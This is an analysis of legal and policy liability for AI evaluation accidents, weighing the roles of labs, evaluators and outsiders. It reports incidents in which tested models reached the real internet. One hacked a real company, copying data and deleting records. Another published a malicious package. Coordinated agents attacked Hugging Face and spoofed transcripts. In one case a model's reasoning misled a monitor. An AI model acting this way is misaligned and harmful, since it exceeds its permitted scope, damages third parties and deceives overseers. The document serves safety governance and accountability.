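This answer is reasonable for AI development in general but weaker for testing, because a lab could cut back its tests and keep selling its models. A strictly liable lab would also pay for harm its models do after release, so skipping a test could cost it more than running one. But that incentive holds only if victims can trace their losses to the model and the lab can still pay. Since harm after release is often hard to trace, the lab's incentive to test is probably weaker than the theory implies.

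An evaluator may also take less care if it knows that the lab always pays. To deal with this, the lab can inspect the evaluator's environment before a test or stop using an evaluator that makes mistakes.

Anthropic promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That promise concerns repairs and is not an admission of legal liability, so it doesn't show that Anthropic supports making labs pay.

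### The evaluator should answer for its own tests

It is harder to find people who argue outright that the evaluator should pay for an accident. The idea is mostly implicit in how other professions work and in a few rules about certifying products.

Applied to Irregular's tests, the argument would be roughly that Irregular built the environment and could have checked its internet connection, and that the labs hired it for its expertise in this kind of work. An engineer or an accountant in that position would normally expect to be liable for careless work and would insure against it. The lab also has limited means of checking a network it doesn't run, so a rule that excused the evaluator would excuse the party best able to spot the problem.

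The EU's AI Act points in this direction by requiring "notified bodies", the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems, to take out appropriate liability insurance. But Langenbucher, a law professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, observes in *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) that the Act doesn't make clear whose claims the insurance should cover. She thinks it more likely covers claims by the company that hired the notified body than claims by third parties. If she is right, even this rule does little for third parties.

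Her paper draws on a long debate about "gatekeepers", outside firms such as auditors and credit-rating agencies that vouch for a company to people who can't check it for themselves. One theory is that reputation keeps them honest, because an auditor with many clients would lose more from a scandal than it could gain from any one client. This doesn't work if outsiders can't see the auditor's mistakes, or if a single client provides too much of its income. Some scholars therefore want gatekeepers to be liable for negligence, under public oversight. Others think a negligence standard is inadequate, citing the rating agencies' failures before the 2008 financial crisis, and prefer strict liability modified by, for example, a cap on what the gatekeeper can owe.

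The reputational theory seems weak for AI evaluators. They have only a few leading labs to work for, so losing one could hurt them badly. Langenbucher argues that a new firm without a reputation to protect may find it rational to please its clients. Weil has a similar worry about proposals to let labs choose and pay their certifiers. He expects labs to shop around for a lenient one, as securities issuers did with the rating agencies.

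One possible remedy is to make the verifier pay for its mistakes. Weil accepts a version of this in which the lab's insurer, which would have to pay out if the lab caused harm, does the verification and is liable for false risk assessments. He cites Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing body that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers and earned its authority while answering to those insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this still works because the manufacturers' customers are usually the people a dangerous product would hurt, so they want the tests to be strict. That reason does not apply to the outsiders in an AI test, who are not customers of any company involved.

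Several other proposals would turn AI evaluation into a regulated profession. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want governments to require audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under public oversight. An article in Fortune (2026) argued for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make the largest labs hire licensed verifiers, and predicted that independent verification would become its own field, with its own auditors and eventually insurers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Their model is the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

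These writers want evaluators to meet professional standards, but they mostly discuss auditors that approve an unsafe model or company. Losing accreditation would punish a careless evaluator without paying for the damage a model had done to someone's database. So the writers support holding evaluators accountable, but they write much less about whether evaluators should have to compensate outsiders.

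#### The objection about access and money

Langenbucher also makes the most developed case against holding AI gatekeepers strictly liable, though she notes that few people have proposed doing so. She argues that these firms usually see only part of a client's data and model, so they are not the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The laws they check against are new and vague, which makes lawsuits hard to predict and insurance expensive. Gatekeepers who fear lawsuits may also insist on more precautions than are worthwhile.

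Her objections are persuasive when an evaluator has missed a danger. An evaluator with a few days and limited access can't guarantee that a model has no hidden abilities, and it would be harsh to make the evaluator pay for every one that turned up later.

They are less persuasive for an accident during a test. The evaluator may have limited access to the model, but it has full access to a network it built itself. Checking whether a machine can reach the internet is easy, and a court doesn't need a settled theory of AI fairness to decide whether somebody should have checked. The lab, however, knows more about how persistent or reckless its model is likely to be. For Irregular's tests, the cheapest cost avoider might be the evaluator for the open connection and the lab for the model's behaviour.

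Someone who wants evaluators to answer for their tests can also reply that strict liability isn't necessary, since an evaluator could be liable only for carelessness, as auditors often are. Langenbucher accepts that negligence claims against certifiers are generally possible but warns that the outcome depends heavily on the country. French courts held the German certifier TÜV Rheinland liable in a scandal over faulty breast implants, while Germany's highest civil court cleared it for the same conduct. She would rather rely on accreditation, rules on independence and disclosure of testing methods.

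An evaluator may still be unable to pay a large claim, and the victim would then lose whatever the evaluator and its insurer couldn't pay. A cap on liability, which some scholars favour for auditors, would keep evaluators in business, but victims would bear any losses above the cap unless the lab covered them.

### Evaluators need legal protection

The case for protecting evaluators is that society needs people outside the labs to look for dangers, and many of them will stop if they might be taken to court for it. The best-known proposal is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

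In Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Longpre and five co-authors summarize their review of seven leading AI developers' policies. In July 2023, many prominent AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. A few rewarded people for finding security flaws, but the leading companies' terms of service still prohibited outside safety research. A researcher who got around a chatbot's safeguards to see whether it posed a national security threat could lose their account or face legal action.

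People who look for security holes in ordinary software have more protection. Many companies promise not to pursue them, there are established customs for reporting flaws, and the US Department of Justice offers some legal safeguards. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI labs adopt similar safe harbours, which would protect good-faith researchers from legal action by the lab and from account suspension. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter supporting the proposal by the time they summarised the campaign.

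They think a safe harbour would lead to more evaluations, by a wider range of people who are more independent of the labs. Speakers at the October 2024 workshop in which Stanford HAI took part also wanted the law to change. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that existing protections for security testing should explicitly cover research into other AI problems, such as discrimination and harmful outputs. Amit Elazari, who runs the policy firm OpenPolicy, saw great urgency about red teaming but "not enough focus on creating the protections" that testers need. Farley and Lansang quote an auditor who said the law was probably the biggest barrier to their work, because of a US statute on computer misuse.

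The labs seem to have been slow to respond. As of February 2025, Stanford HAI reported that still no major developer had comprehensive protections. Some testers had partial cover by then. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, told the workshop that these programmes had reduced participants' legal risk. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours among the next steps for policymakers and developers, which suggests that protection remained incomplete almost two years after the open letter.

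Legislators have also considered protecting the labs themselves from liability. A California bill that failed in 2026 would have shielded labs from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body. Connecticut passed a weaker version, under which certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it, according to Weil.

#### Claims that a safe harbour would not stop

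The 2024 proposal has limited bearing on the 2026 accidents. It was mainly for researchers who test a model without the lab's permission, whereas Irregular and AISI had permission. More importantly, it protects testers only from the lab. A lab can promise not to sue an evaluator, but it can't waive the claims of a company whose database its model has copied. Even if all four labs had adopted the proposal in full, Irregular would have been just as exposed to claims from the organisations its tests harmed.

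Most safe-harbour proposals share this limit. To block claims by outsiders, a legislature would have to remove or restrict their right to sue. A lab could instead indemnify the evaluator, in which case outsiders could still sue but the lab would bear the cost.

Brundage and colleagues address the problem more directly than most. They want "targeted" safe harbours for auditing as well as research, available only to auditors who follow established best practices. They also want to avoid "a liability gap", presumably a situation in which nobody has to pay for a real loss. The paper's many authors include Weil and staff at two evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, although not every author endorses every claim. People can evidently want both protection for evaluators and strict liability for labs.

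Irregular's argument that realistic tests sometimes need internet access is a reason to accept some risk to outsiders, but it doesn't settle who should pay for any harm. If anything, it strengthens the outsiders' case for compensation, since the evaluator would be knowingly exposing them to risk for other people's benefit.

The main objection in principle to giving evaluators immunity from outsiders' claims is that someone else must then bear the loss. If the lab isn't liable either, an organisation that never agreed to the test pays for it.

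Weil argues that a lab with a liability shield loses its reason to take every precaution worth the cost, and does only what it must to keep the shield. An evaluator whose protection depended on a list of best practices might do the same. It might complete every item on the list but overlook a fictional company name that matched a real website, because nobody had thought to include that check.

Brundage and colleagues would presumably reply that a conditional safe harbour still leaves careless evaluators liable, and that an accreditation body can update the list as people learn from accidents. That is a fair answer when the evaluator was careless, but it doesn't help an outsider who suffered a loss even though the evaluator followed every rule. Protecting the evaluator in those cases is much easier to defend if the lab or a public fund compensates the victim.

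### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about fairness, and evidence won't settle it. But each position also relies on factual claims that its opponents could challenge:

- Control of the test environment. The case against the evaluator is strongest if it alone could have closed the connection or stopped the run. It weakens if the lab wrote the prompt, approved the setup or could watch the model as it worked.
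- What the law already provides. New strict liability matters less if an outsider can already recover from a careless lab or evaluator. If outsiders have little chance of winning such a case, evaluators have less need of protection from them.
- Ability to pay. Nobody outside the companies knows how large a claim an evaluator could survive, or how much of it insurance would cover. Making evaluators liable does little for victims if the answer is not very much.
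- The value of accreditation. Supporters of professional standards assume that an accrediting body could have caught the kind of mistake that Irregular made. An accredited evaluator might instead have good paperwork and the same open connection.
- The effect on testing. Liability might make evaluators check their networks more carefully, or it might lead them to avoid aggressive testing and turn down the most dangerous models. The case for legal protection depends largely on how often the second happens.

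## Who controls the test environment

A simple way to divide liability is to make each company pay when something under its control goes wrong. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies similar logic to computer security, proposing that governments require AI developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure "the systems they control".

This seems fair, and it gives whoever controls the environment a reason to manage it well. It is harder to apply to Irregular's tests, because the lab controlled some parts and the evaluator controlled others. For a few parts, it isn't clear that anyone was in charge.

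### The Irregular tests, layer by layer

The table covers the tests that went wrong with Anthropic's models, as Anthropic and Irregular have described them.

| Layer | Who set it | Who else was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic trained and supplied it | Nobody |
| Removed safeguards | Anthropic left off its usual classifiers and misuse monitoring | Irregular's part in this decision is not public |
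| Prompt | Anthropic, including the false statement about internet access | Irregular says the instructions in one scenario gave the target's name and internal addresses, but not who wrote them |
| Fictional target | Irregular chose and checked the name | Neither company mentions a check by the lab |
| Network access | Irregular built the environment, and the connection was open by mistake | Disputed: Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies |
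| Deadline | Not public | Irregular's typical turnaround is 48 to 72 hours, and the labs decide when to release their models |
| Real-time monitoring | Apparently nobody | Either company could have done it |
| Log review | Not public | Anthropic held transcripts, and says both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly |

Responsibility is easiest to assign for the model and the fictional target. If the only problem had been a badly chosen name, it would be reasonable to blame Irregular, but the labs still had some influence on the test as a whole. Irregular wrote that both its partners and its own staff had identified the malicious employee in that scenario as a risk worth testing.

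It is less clear who was running the tests. Irregular says it routinely runs evaluations for the labs, but Anthropic said the four incidents happened in "cybersecurity evaluations we regularly run before release", which its partner had built. Anthropic had a chance to check the connection each time if it started the runs itself, but it may have seen little until the transcripts arrived if Irregular started them.

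The network connection matters most, and the evidence on it points somewhat towards Irregular. Some of Irregular's tests use the internet on purpose, so a customer could easily have been wrong about which setting applied. However, OpenAI also understood its tests to be isolated, and its models, like Anthropic's, were told they had no internet access. A misunderstanding by Anthropic alone would not explain why both customers were wrong about this. Still, both labs may have assumed, without asking, that the network was closed.

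#### The deadline

Irregular's short turnaround leaves little time for review. According to Anthropic, each run that went wrong took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the longest would have taken almost half of a 72-hour window. An evaluator can run many simulations at once, but nobody can review a complete transcript until the run has finished, and by then the report may be nearly due.

Neither company has disclosed who set the deadlines for these tests. The time pressure probably came from the labs' release schedules, although Irregular accepted the work and could presumably have asked for more time. A lab that leaves its evaluator no time for a safety check should bear some responsibility if the evaluator skips it. That doesn't excuse Irregular for the open connection, which would have taken very little time to check.

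#### Monitoring and logs

Anyone watching these tests would have had plenty of time to step in. Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published its malicious package at around its 1,400th. A simple network alert might have been enough, because any connection to the public internet is suspicious in an environment that is supposed to be sealed, apart from the one to the model itself. Irregular objects that hacking logs always look suspicious, which is a good point about transcripts, but a network alert doesn't depend on reading them. Irregular was probably in the best position to set one up.

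Members of Congress have asked who was responsible for monitoring the test environments. In a second letter to Anthropic, dated September 2 and published by his office, Representative Greg Casar called the company's reply to the August letter "insufficient". He asked again whether anyone at either company had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before July 23, a question he said Anthropic had not addressed. He also asked whether network logs of the test environments were collected, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He wanted answers by September 15.

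Anthropic's assessment that month supplied some of what Casar had asked for, including more results from its follow-up experiments and the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The question about network logs does not appear to have been answered publicly.

A transcript is a poor substitute for a network log because it records what the model wrote and what came back, while a network log records the machine's connections regardless of what the model wrote. This difference mattered in the Hugging Face case. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the case and found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

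Casar's "if anyone" exposes a weakness in the idea that liability should follow control. If nobody had the job of reading the logs, nobody controlled that layer, and a company could reduce its liability by not looking. It makes more sense to ask who could have done the job most cheaply. That was probably Irregular for the network logs and, for the transcripts, Anthropic, which found three incidents within a day of starting its search.

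### Where the test runs

Some of this confusion might disappear if one organisation ran the whole test. The lab or the evaluator could host it, or both could use a government or other neutral facility.

#### The lab hosts

When the lab hosts a test, it controls the model, the network and the monitoring. It can also install tools that an outside evaluator may not have. In August, Anthropic described a new classifier for its internal tests that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

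When a lab hosts the test itself, it is clearer who is to blame for a failure, but labs make configuration mistakes too. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found several misconfigured environments that models had made use of, although none of these led to a break-in to an outside system. OpenAI's own environment failed much more seriously in the Hugging Face case. According to noze, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

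The evaluator also loses some independence. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) include having no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially or operationally. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement is surely a kind of operational dependence, even if METR takes no fee.

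This dependence affects what the public learns. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. But Anthropic made no redactions to the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it could have vetoed the whole review.

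OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's own version, with METR and three other organisations. The protocols include a secure on-site environment and a way to resolve disputes. Transluce, one of the four, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. AI safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that they will not have the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged.

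These embedded teams mostly review the labs' own work rather than attack mock networks. But an evaluator that ran hacking tests inside a lab would probably face similar limits. If such a test harmed an outsider, the lab would be the obvious party to blame, because the evaluator couldn't have changed the lab's network. The evaluator might still share the blame if it had written a reckless scenario.

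#### The evaluator hosts

An evaluator that hosts its own tests can choose its methods more freely and keep its own records. It also has to protect access to powerful models, usually with far less money than a lab has.

METR (2026) has acknowledged how hard it is to secure a test environment. In March, a faulty app on a researcher's cloud machine let an attacker steal a key to publicly available models and use about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally generate heavy traffic and partly because the model's developer had provided the access for free, so METR had no bill to check. The developer presumably absorbed most of the loss.

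In May, outside attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive model data, though it believes nobody stole any. METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public applications from its internal systems. Separately, an initial scan of METR's own evaluations found no evidence that a model had hacked a third party.

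It is hardest to say who could have prevented an accident when the evaluator runs the network. The evaluator can close the connection, but if the lab keeps the model on its own servers, every request passes through them, and the lab can stop a run by refusing those requests. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the Irregular incidents. A lab with such a monitor could therefore prevent many accidents in an evaluator's test environment, so it would be hard to argue that only the evaluator was in control.

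#### A government or neutral facility hosts

A government tester doesn't depend on a lab's fees and may be more willing to publish its own mistakes, as AISI did. It can also afford dedicated security monitoring, which is how AISI caught its July incident quickly.

AISI's prompt also set clearer boundaries than Anthropic's prompts had in the Irregular tests. According to OpenAI, it identified the networks the models could attack and named several out-of-scope systems. The prompt did not explain how the models could use the open internet, and AISI thinks this may have contributed to the incident. AISI controlled the prompt, the network and the monitoring, so it could have prevented the incident by itself. The labs could have helped by supplying less reckless models or by refusing to have their classifiers turned off.

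OpenAI's policy proposals would strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release. A neutral facility could also rent a secure network to private evaluators, but that would not necessarily simplify liability. The lab would supply the model, the evaluator would write the scenario and the facility would run the network, so three organisations could dispute who was liable instead of two. The facility would need a clear duty to check every test before it starts, and the power to stop any test.

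Who should host a test probably depends on how dangerous it is. A lab or government facility makes sense for the most dangerous hacking tests, where containment matters more than the evaluator's independence. Evaluators should still be able to host tests in which a model has little opportunity to harm outsiders, because giving up independence there would improve safety less.

### The labs' new rules for outside testers

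Since the incidents, Anthropic has taken more control of tests it doesn't host. In August, it asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Isolation. Hacking tests should run without internet access by default, connected only to the model, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic and the evaluator will consider exceptions together, based on whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.
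- Checks before the test. The evaluator should have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, and should confirm that the task is solvable. Models often look elsewhere when a target is offline.
- Written scope. Every prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed. It should instruct the model not to use the internet, which is safer than asserting that there is no internet.
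- Live monitoring. A monitor that knows the scope should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks the rules, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally and has resumed outside testing with them in place. The practices address most of the gaps in the table, including the open connection and the missing monitoring. The main gap they leave is the deadline. Anthropic wants evaluators to test for escapes at length before an evaluation begins, ideally over many attempts, but the published practices don't give them more time. An evaluator with 48 hours might have to choose between following the practices and delivering its results on time.

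OpenAI has published less detail. The review it promised in August also covers requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, the handling of credentials, and when a test must stop. In September, it published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs would have time to fix problems before the assessors publish and could request redactions. The principles seem to cover access and publication more than containment. Google and Meta don't appear to have published comparable rules for outside testers.

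### Does setting the rules make a lab more responsible?

There is a good argument that Anthropic's conditions give it control over the test environment. Evaluators have little choice but to accept them, since refusing may mean losing access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's language has also become firmer. In August it described "best practices" that it had asked partners to commit to, but in September it referred to "requirements that third-party partners must meet". The more closely a lab dictates how a test works, the more the evaluator resembles the lab's own staff. The law has its own tests for when control over a contractor creates liability.

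The lab may also impose a rule that doesn't work well. Anthropic tested written scope limits by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to stay within bounds. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A boundary set at the start of a run with hundreds of turns might have even less effect.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. One of Anthropic's offline monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the figure rose to about 50%. Yet the practices call for evaluators to monitor the reasoning along with everything else. If an evaluator builds such a monitor and a model's reasoning misleads it, Anthropic should share the blame. Anthropic would have a stronger case if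 it had given the evaluator one of the live monitors that worked.

The main argument against making a lab liable because it wrote safety rules is that a cautious lawyer might then advise it to write none, which would leave outsiders worse off. A lab that gives its evaluator a dangerous model and no instructions shouldn't owe less than one that tries to help. The evaluator also keeps real control under Anthropic's practices, because it still has to build the environment and carry out the checks.

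Responsibility should probably follow particular decisions. The lab should answer for a defective rule, an impossible deadline or an exception it agreed to, such as internet access. The evaluator should answer for ignoring a workable rule or reporting a check it never carried out. The lab should share responsibility for such a false report if it could easily have checked the evaluator's work and never did. In July, Anthropic promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, but it has published little about how it will verify that they follow the new practices.

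Anthropic seems to accept a good deal of responsibility in principle. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), about a consultancy that will evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, states that "The safety of our models remains our responsibility". That would make it awkward for Anthropic to blame an evaluator for a model's reckless behavior, but it isn't a promise to pay for damage caused by an evaluator's badly configured network.

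### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be any written record that Anthropic and Irregular made of the network setup before the first test. If the specification ruled out internet access, Irregular bears most of the blame for the open connection. If Irregular disclosed the connection and Anthropic overlooked it, Anthropic bears much of the blame. If neither company wrote anything down, both were careless. Irregular's plan for a clearer setup process suggests that the earlier records may be incomplete.

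METR's investigation of the four incidents could help, particularly if METR makes findings on fault as well as the models' behaviour. METR has published such work before, releasing its findings on the Hugging Face case in August. But Anthropic doesn't mention Irregular's staff or network records in its description of the agreement, and METR may need both to establish why the connection was open. Irregular could fill the gap by publishing its own findings on the configuration and answering Casar's question about who was supposed to read the logs.

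## Who is liable to outsiders harmed by a test

During a test run by the contractor Irregular, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the systems of a real company whose web domain matched the name of the test's fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company had no contract with Irregular or Anthropic, so if it sued, it would have to rely on tort law and on statutes against hacking.

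An outsider harmed by the test would probably have a reasonable negligence claim against Irregular and a weaker but plausible one against Anthropic. Claims under the hacking statutes look less promising, because nobody at either company seems to have meant the model to enter a real system. These are only predictions, since no US court appears to have decided a case about a contractor's AI test. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that existing law may have no clear-cut answer. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

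Tort law also varies between US states, and nobody has said publicly where the affected organisations are. California is a sensible place to start because Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered there.

### Finding out what happened

The harmed company's first problem is getting evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that in both the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's first three incidents, the party that caused the harm held the main record of it.

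The law doesn't always require that party to tell the victim. California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but these are mostly events that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A break-in at one company's database falls far below that threshold. Data-breach laws might require the hacked company to tell its users, but it can't do that until it learns of the break-in.

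Suing would give the company much better access to evidence. US courts can order defendants to hand over relevant documents, so the company could ask for the contract between Anthropic and Irregular, the specification of the test environment and the network logs. These would probably show who had promised to check the internet connection.

The company could also use the defendants' published statements, since a court will usually admit a defendant's own statements against it. Anthropic's remark that careful checks of every internet path would have helped reveal the problem could be quite damaging. But US rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using a defendant's later safety improvements to prove earlier carelessness, because companies might otherwise put off making them. The company would therefore mostly be unable to use Anthropic's August practices for outside testers for that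 purpose.

### The claim against the evaluator

In a negligence claim against Irregular, the duty of care is probably the easiest part to establish. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and courts make exceptions only for clear policy reasons. The main relevant exception is for purely financial losses.

One well-known way to think about carelessness comes from Learned Hand, a US appeals judge, who suggested in 1947 that a party is negligent if

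B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely put numbers into this formula, but it suits an open internet connection well, because B, the cost of checking for one, is tiny.

Irregular says models strayed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so it might argue that P was tiny too. But it runs thousands of simulations for each new model. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, an evaluator running 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance that at least one would stray. The true rate was lower, and a stray run doesn't always hurt anyone. Still, the check was so small a burden that skipping it would be hard to defend.

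A defendant usually needs to be able to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact victim, and it seems obvious that a hacking model with a live connection might hack something. This weakens Irregular's better argument, which is that it could not have foreseen this particular accident because the matching domain was obscure. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may also treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. An evaluator could hardly say that the danger was unknown for any test after July 2026.

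Irregular could also argue that the company was partly to blame because its site lacked common security practices. In California, a plaintiff's own carelessness reduces its damages in proportion to its share of the fault but doesn't defeat the claim. A jury might reduce the award for this reason, though it might also be unsympathetic to the argument coming from the firm whose test resulted in the break-in.

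### The claim against the lab

An employer is normally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, but a client is usually not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor. The rule for contractors is in section 409 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The usual justification is that the client doesn't direct how the contractor works, and that the contractor can insure against accidents and include the cost in its price.

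Irregular is almost certainly an independent contractor, because it has its own staff and methods and several competing clients. Anthropic would start with an advantage under the general rule, but sections 410 to 429 contain so many exceptions that a Minnesota court in 1937 called the rule mainly "a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions".

#### Retained control

Under section 414, a client that keeps control of part of the work is liable if it uses that control carelessly. According to the official comment, a general right to stop the work, inspect it or receive reports is not enough. The client must keep enough control that the contractor is not entirely free to do the work in its own way.

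Much of Anthropic's involvement in Irregular's tests doesn't seem to count as keeping control of them. Anthropic received transcripts and could presumably have stopped a run by cutting off the model. But it also wrote the prompt the model acted on, which included a false statement about internet access. A court might accept that Anthropic had kept control of the prompt but not of the network.

This exception is more relevant to tests run since August, because an evaluator that must follow Anthropic's newer conditions for outside testers has less freedom than Irregular seems to have had. But courts often distinguish between a client that sets safety requirements and one that directs how the contractor meets them, so the conditions alone may not be enough for the exception to apply.

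#### Careless selection

Section 411 makes a client liable if it fails to take reasonable care to hire a competent and careful contractor. Such a failure would be hard to show for the tests in the first half of 2026. Irregular was a well-funded specialist that several leading labs used, and nothing public suggests they had reason to doubt its competence or care.

The argument would be stronger against a lab that hired an evaluator with a known containment failure without checking what the evaluator had fixed. It probably wouldn't help against a lab that hired a competent evaluator with too little money to pay a claim, because courts have mostly declined to treat a lack of money or insurance as incompetence.

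#### Dangerous work

The exceptions for dangerous work fit safety tests best. Under section 416, if a client should recognise that the work poses a "peculiar risk" to others without special precautions, it is liable when the contractor carelessly fails to take them, even if the contract required them. Section 427 contains a similar rule for dangers inherent in the work, and under section 413 the client is liable for its own failure to require precautions.

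Anthropic's statement that these tests are safe only if the evaluator contains them properly comes close to describing such a risk. The lab would not be liable for carelessness unrelated to the special danger, such as an Irregular employee crashing a car on the way to a meeting about the test. An open connection, however, is directly related to that danger.

Section 427A goes further and covers abnormally dangerous activities. Courts have not yet accepted Porcaro's argument that advanced AI belongs in that category. If they did, a lab could not escape strict liability by hiring a contractor to run the test.

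A serious problem with all these exceptions is that the Restatement defines them in terms of physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to land or physical property. Deleting records might qualify, although US courts have disagreed, largely in insurance cases, about whether data counts as physical property. Copying data almost certainly doesn't qualify. A court could extend the exceptions by analogy, but a cautious one might leave that to the legislature.

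#### The lab's own carelessness

The company could avoid the contractor rule by suing Anthropic for its own conduct. Anthropic supplied an unusually persistent model, left off the classifiers that would have blocked the attack, wrote a false prompt and failed to monitor the runs as they happened.

This is probably the best claim against a lab. Anthropic would reply that switching off the safeguards is the point of a capability test and that it reasonably trusted a specialist to build a closed network. That is a fair answer to the complaint about classifiers, but a less convincing one to the complaint about the prompt, because Anthropic apparently hadn't verified what it told its model about the network.

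A lab might also argue that it monitored its tests no worse than other labs did. METR has testified to Congress that many AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). Evidence of common practice would help the lab somewhat, but US courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless.

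This kind of claim matters even more when the evaluator isn't a contractor. METR takes no fee, and AISI is part of the UK government, so a lab that gives them a model hasn't hired them in the ordinary sense, and the exceptions would be hard to apply. An outsider could instead argue by analogy to negligent entrustment, under which someone who lends a car to a person they know to be a reckless driver can be liable for the crash. But the outsider would have to show that the lab had reason to expect poor containment from METR or AISI, which would have been difficult before the summer of 2026.

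### Losses that are only financial

Even if the company proves carelessness, negligence law may not cover everything it lost. American courts are reluctant to award damages for financial losses to someone who had no dealings with the defendant and suffered no injury or property damage. They worry that one accident can cause such losses to an almost unlimited number of people.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in 2019, after a gas leak at Aliso Canyon forced thousands of people out of their homes near Los Angeles. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. The court rejected their negligence claims because the leak had not damaged their property. It allowed an exception when the defendant and the plaintiff have a special relationship, for instance because the defendant's work was meant to affect the plaintiff. Irregular's tests were not meant to affect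 anyone outside the test environment, so that exception probably doesn't help outsiders harmed by them.

The hacked company has a stronger claim than a shop near the gas leak. The model entered and changed the company's own systems, and only one or a handful of companies would be affected this way, so a court needn't fear endless claims. Paying to restore deleted records looks like ordinary compensation for damage. It is less clear that the company could recover lost sales or the cost of notifying users, particularly if the model only copied data.

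The company could also sue for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, but this doesn't help much with copied data either. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected such a claim over unwanted emails to Intel's employees because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. Trespass also requires an intentional act, so the company would face the same difficulty as under the hacking statutes.

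### When both companies are at fault

A jury could find both Irregular and Anthropic negligent. California lets a plaintiff collect all of its economic losses from any defendant that shares the blame. If a jury put 80% of the fault on Irregular and 20% on Anthropic, the harmed company could recover all of those losses from Anthropic. Anthropic could then claim 80% back from Irregular, unless their contract provided otherwise.

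This makes a small share of fault very expensive for the richer defendant. It also protects the outsider if the evaluator can't pay a judgment, as long as the lab was negligent too. In many other states, a defendant pays only its own share, at least if that share is small. An outsider there could fail to recover most of its loss if the evaluator was mostly at fault and couldn't pay.

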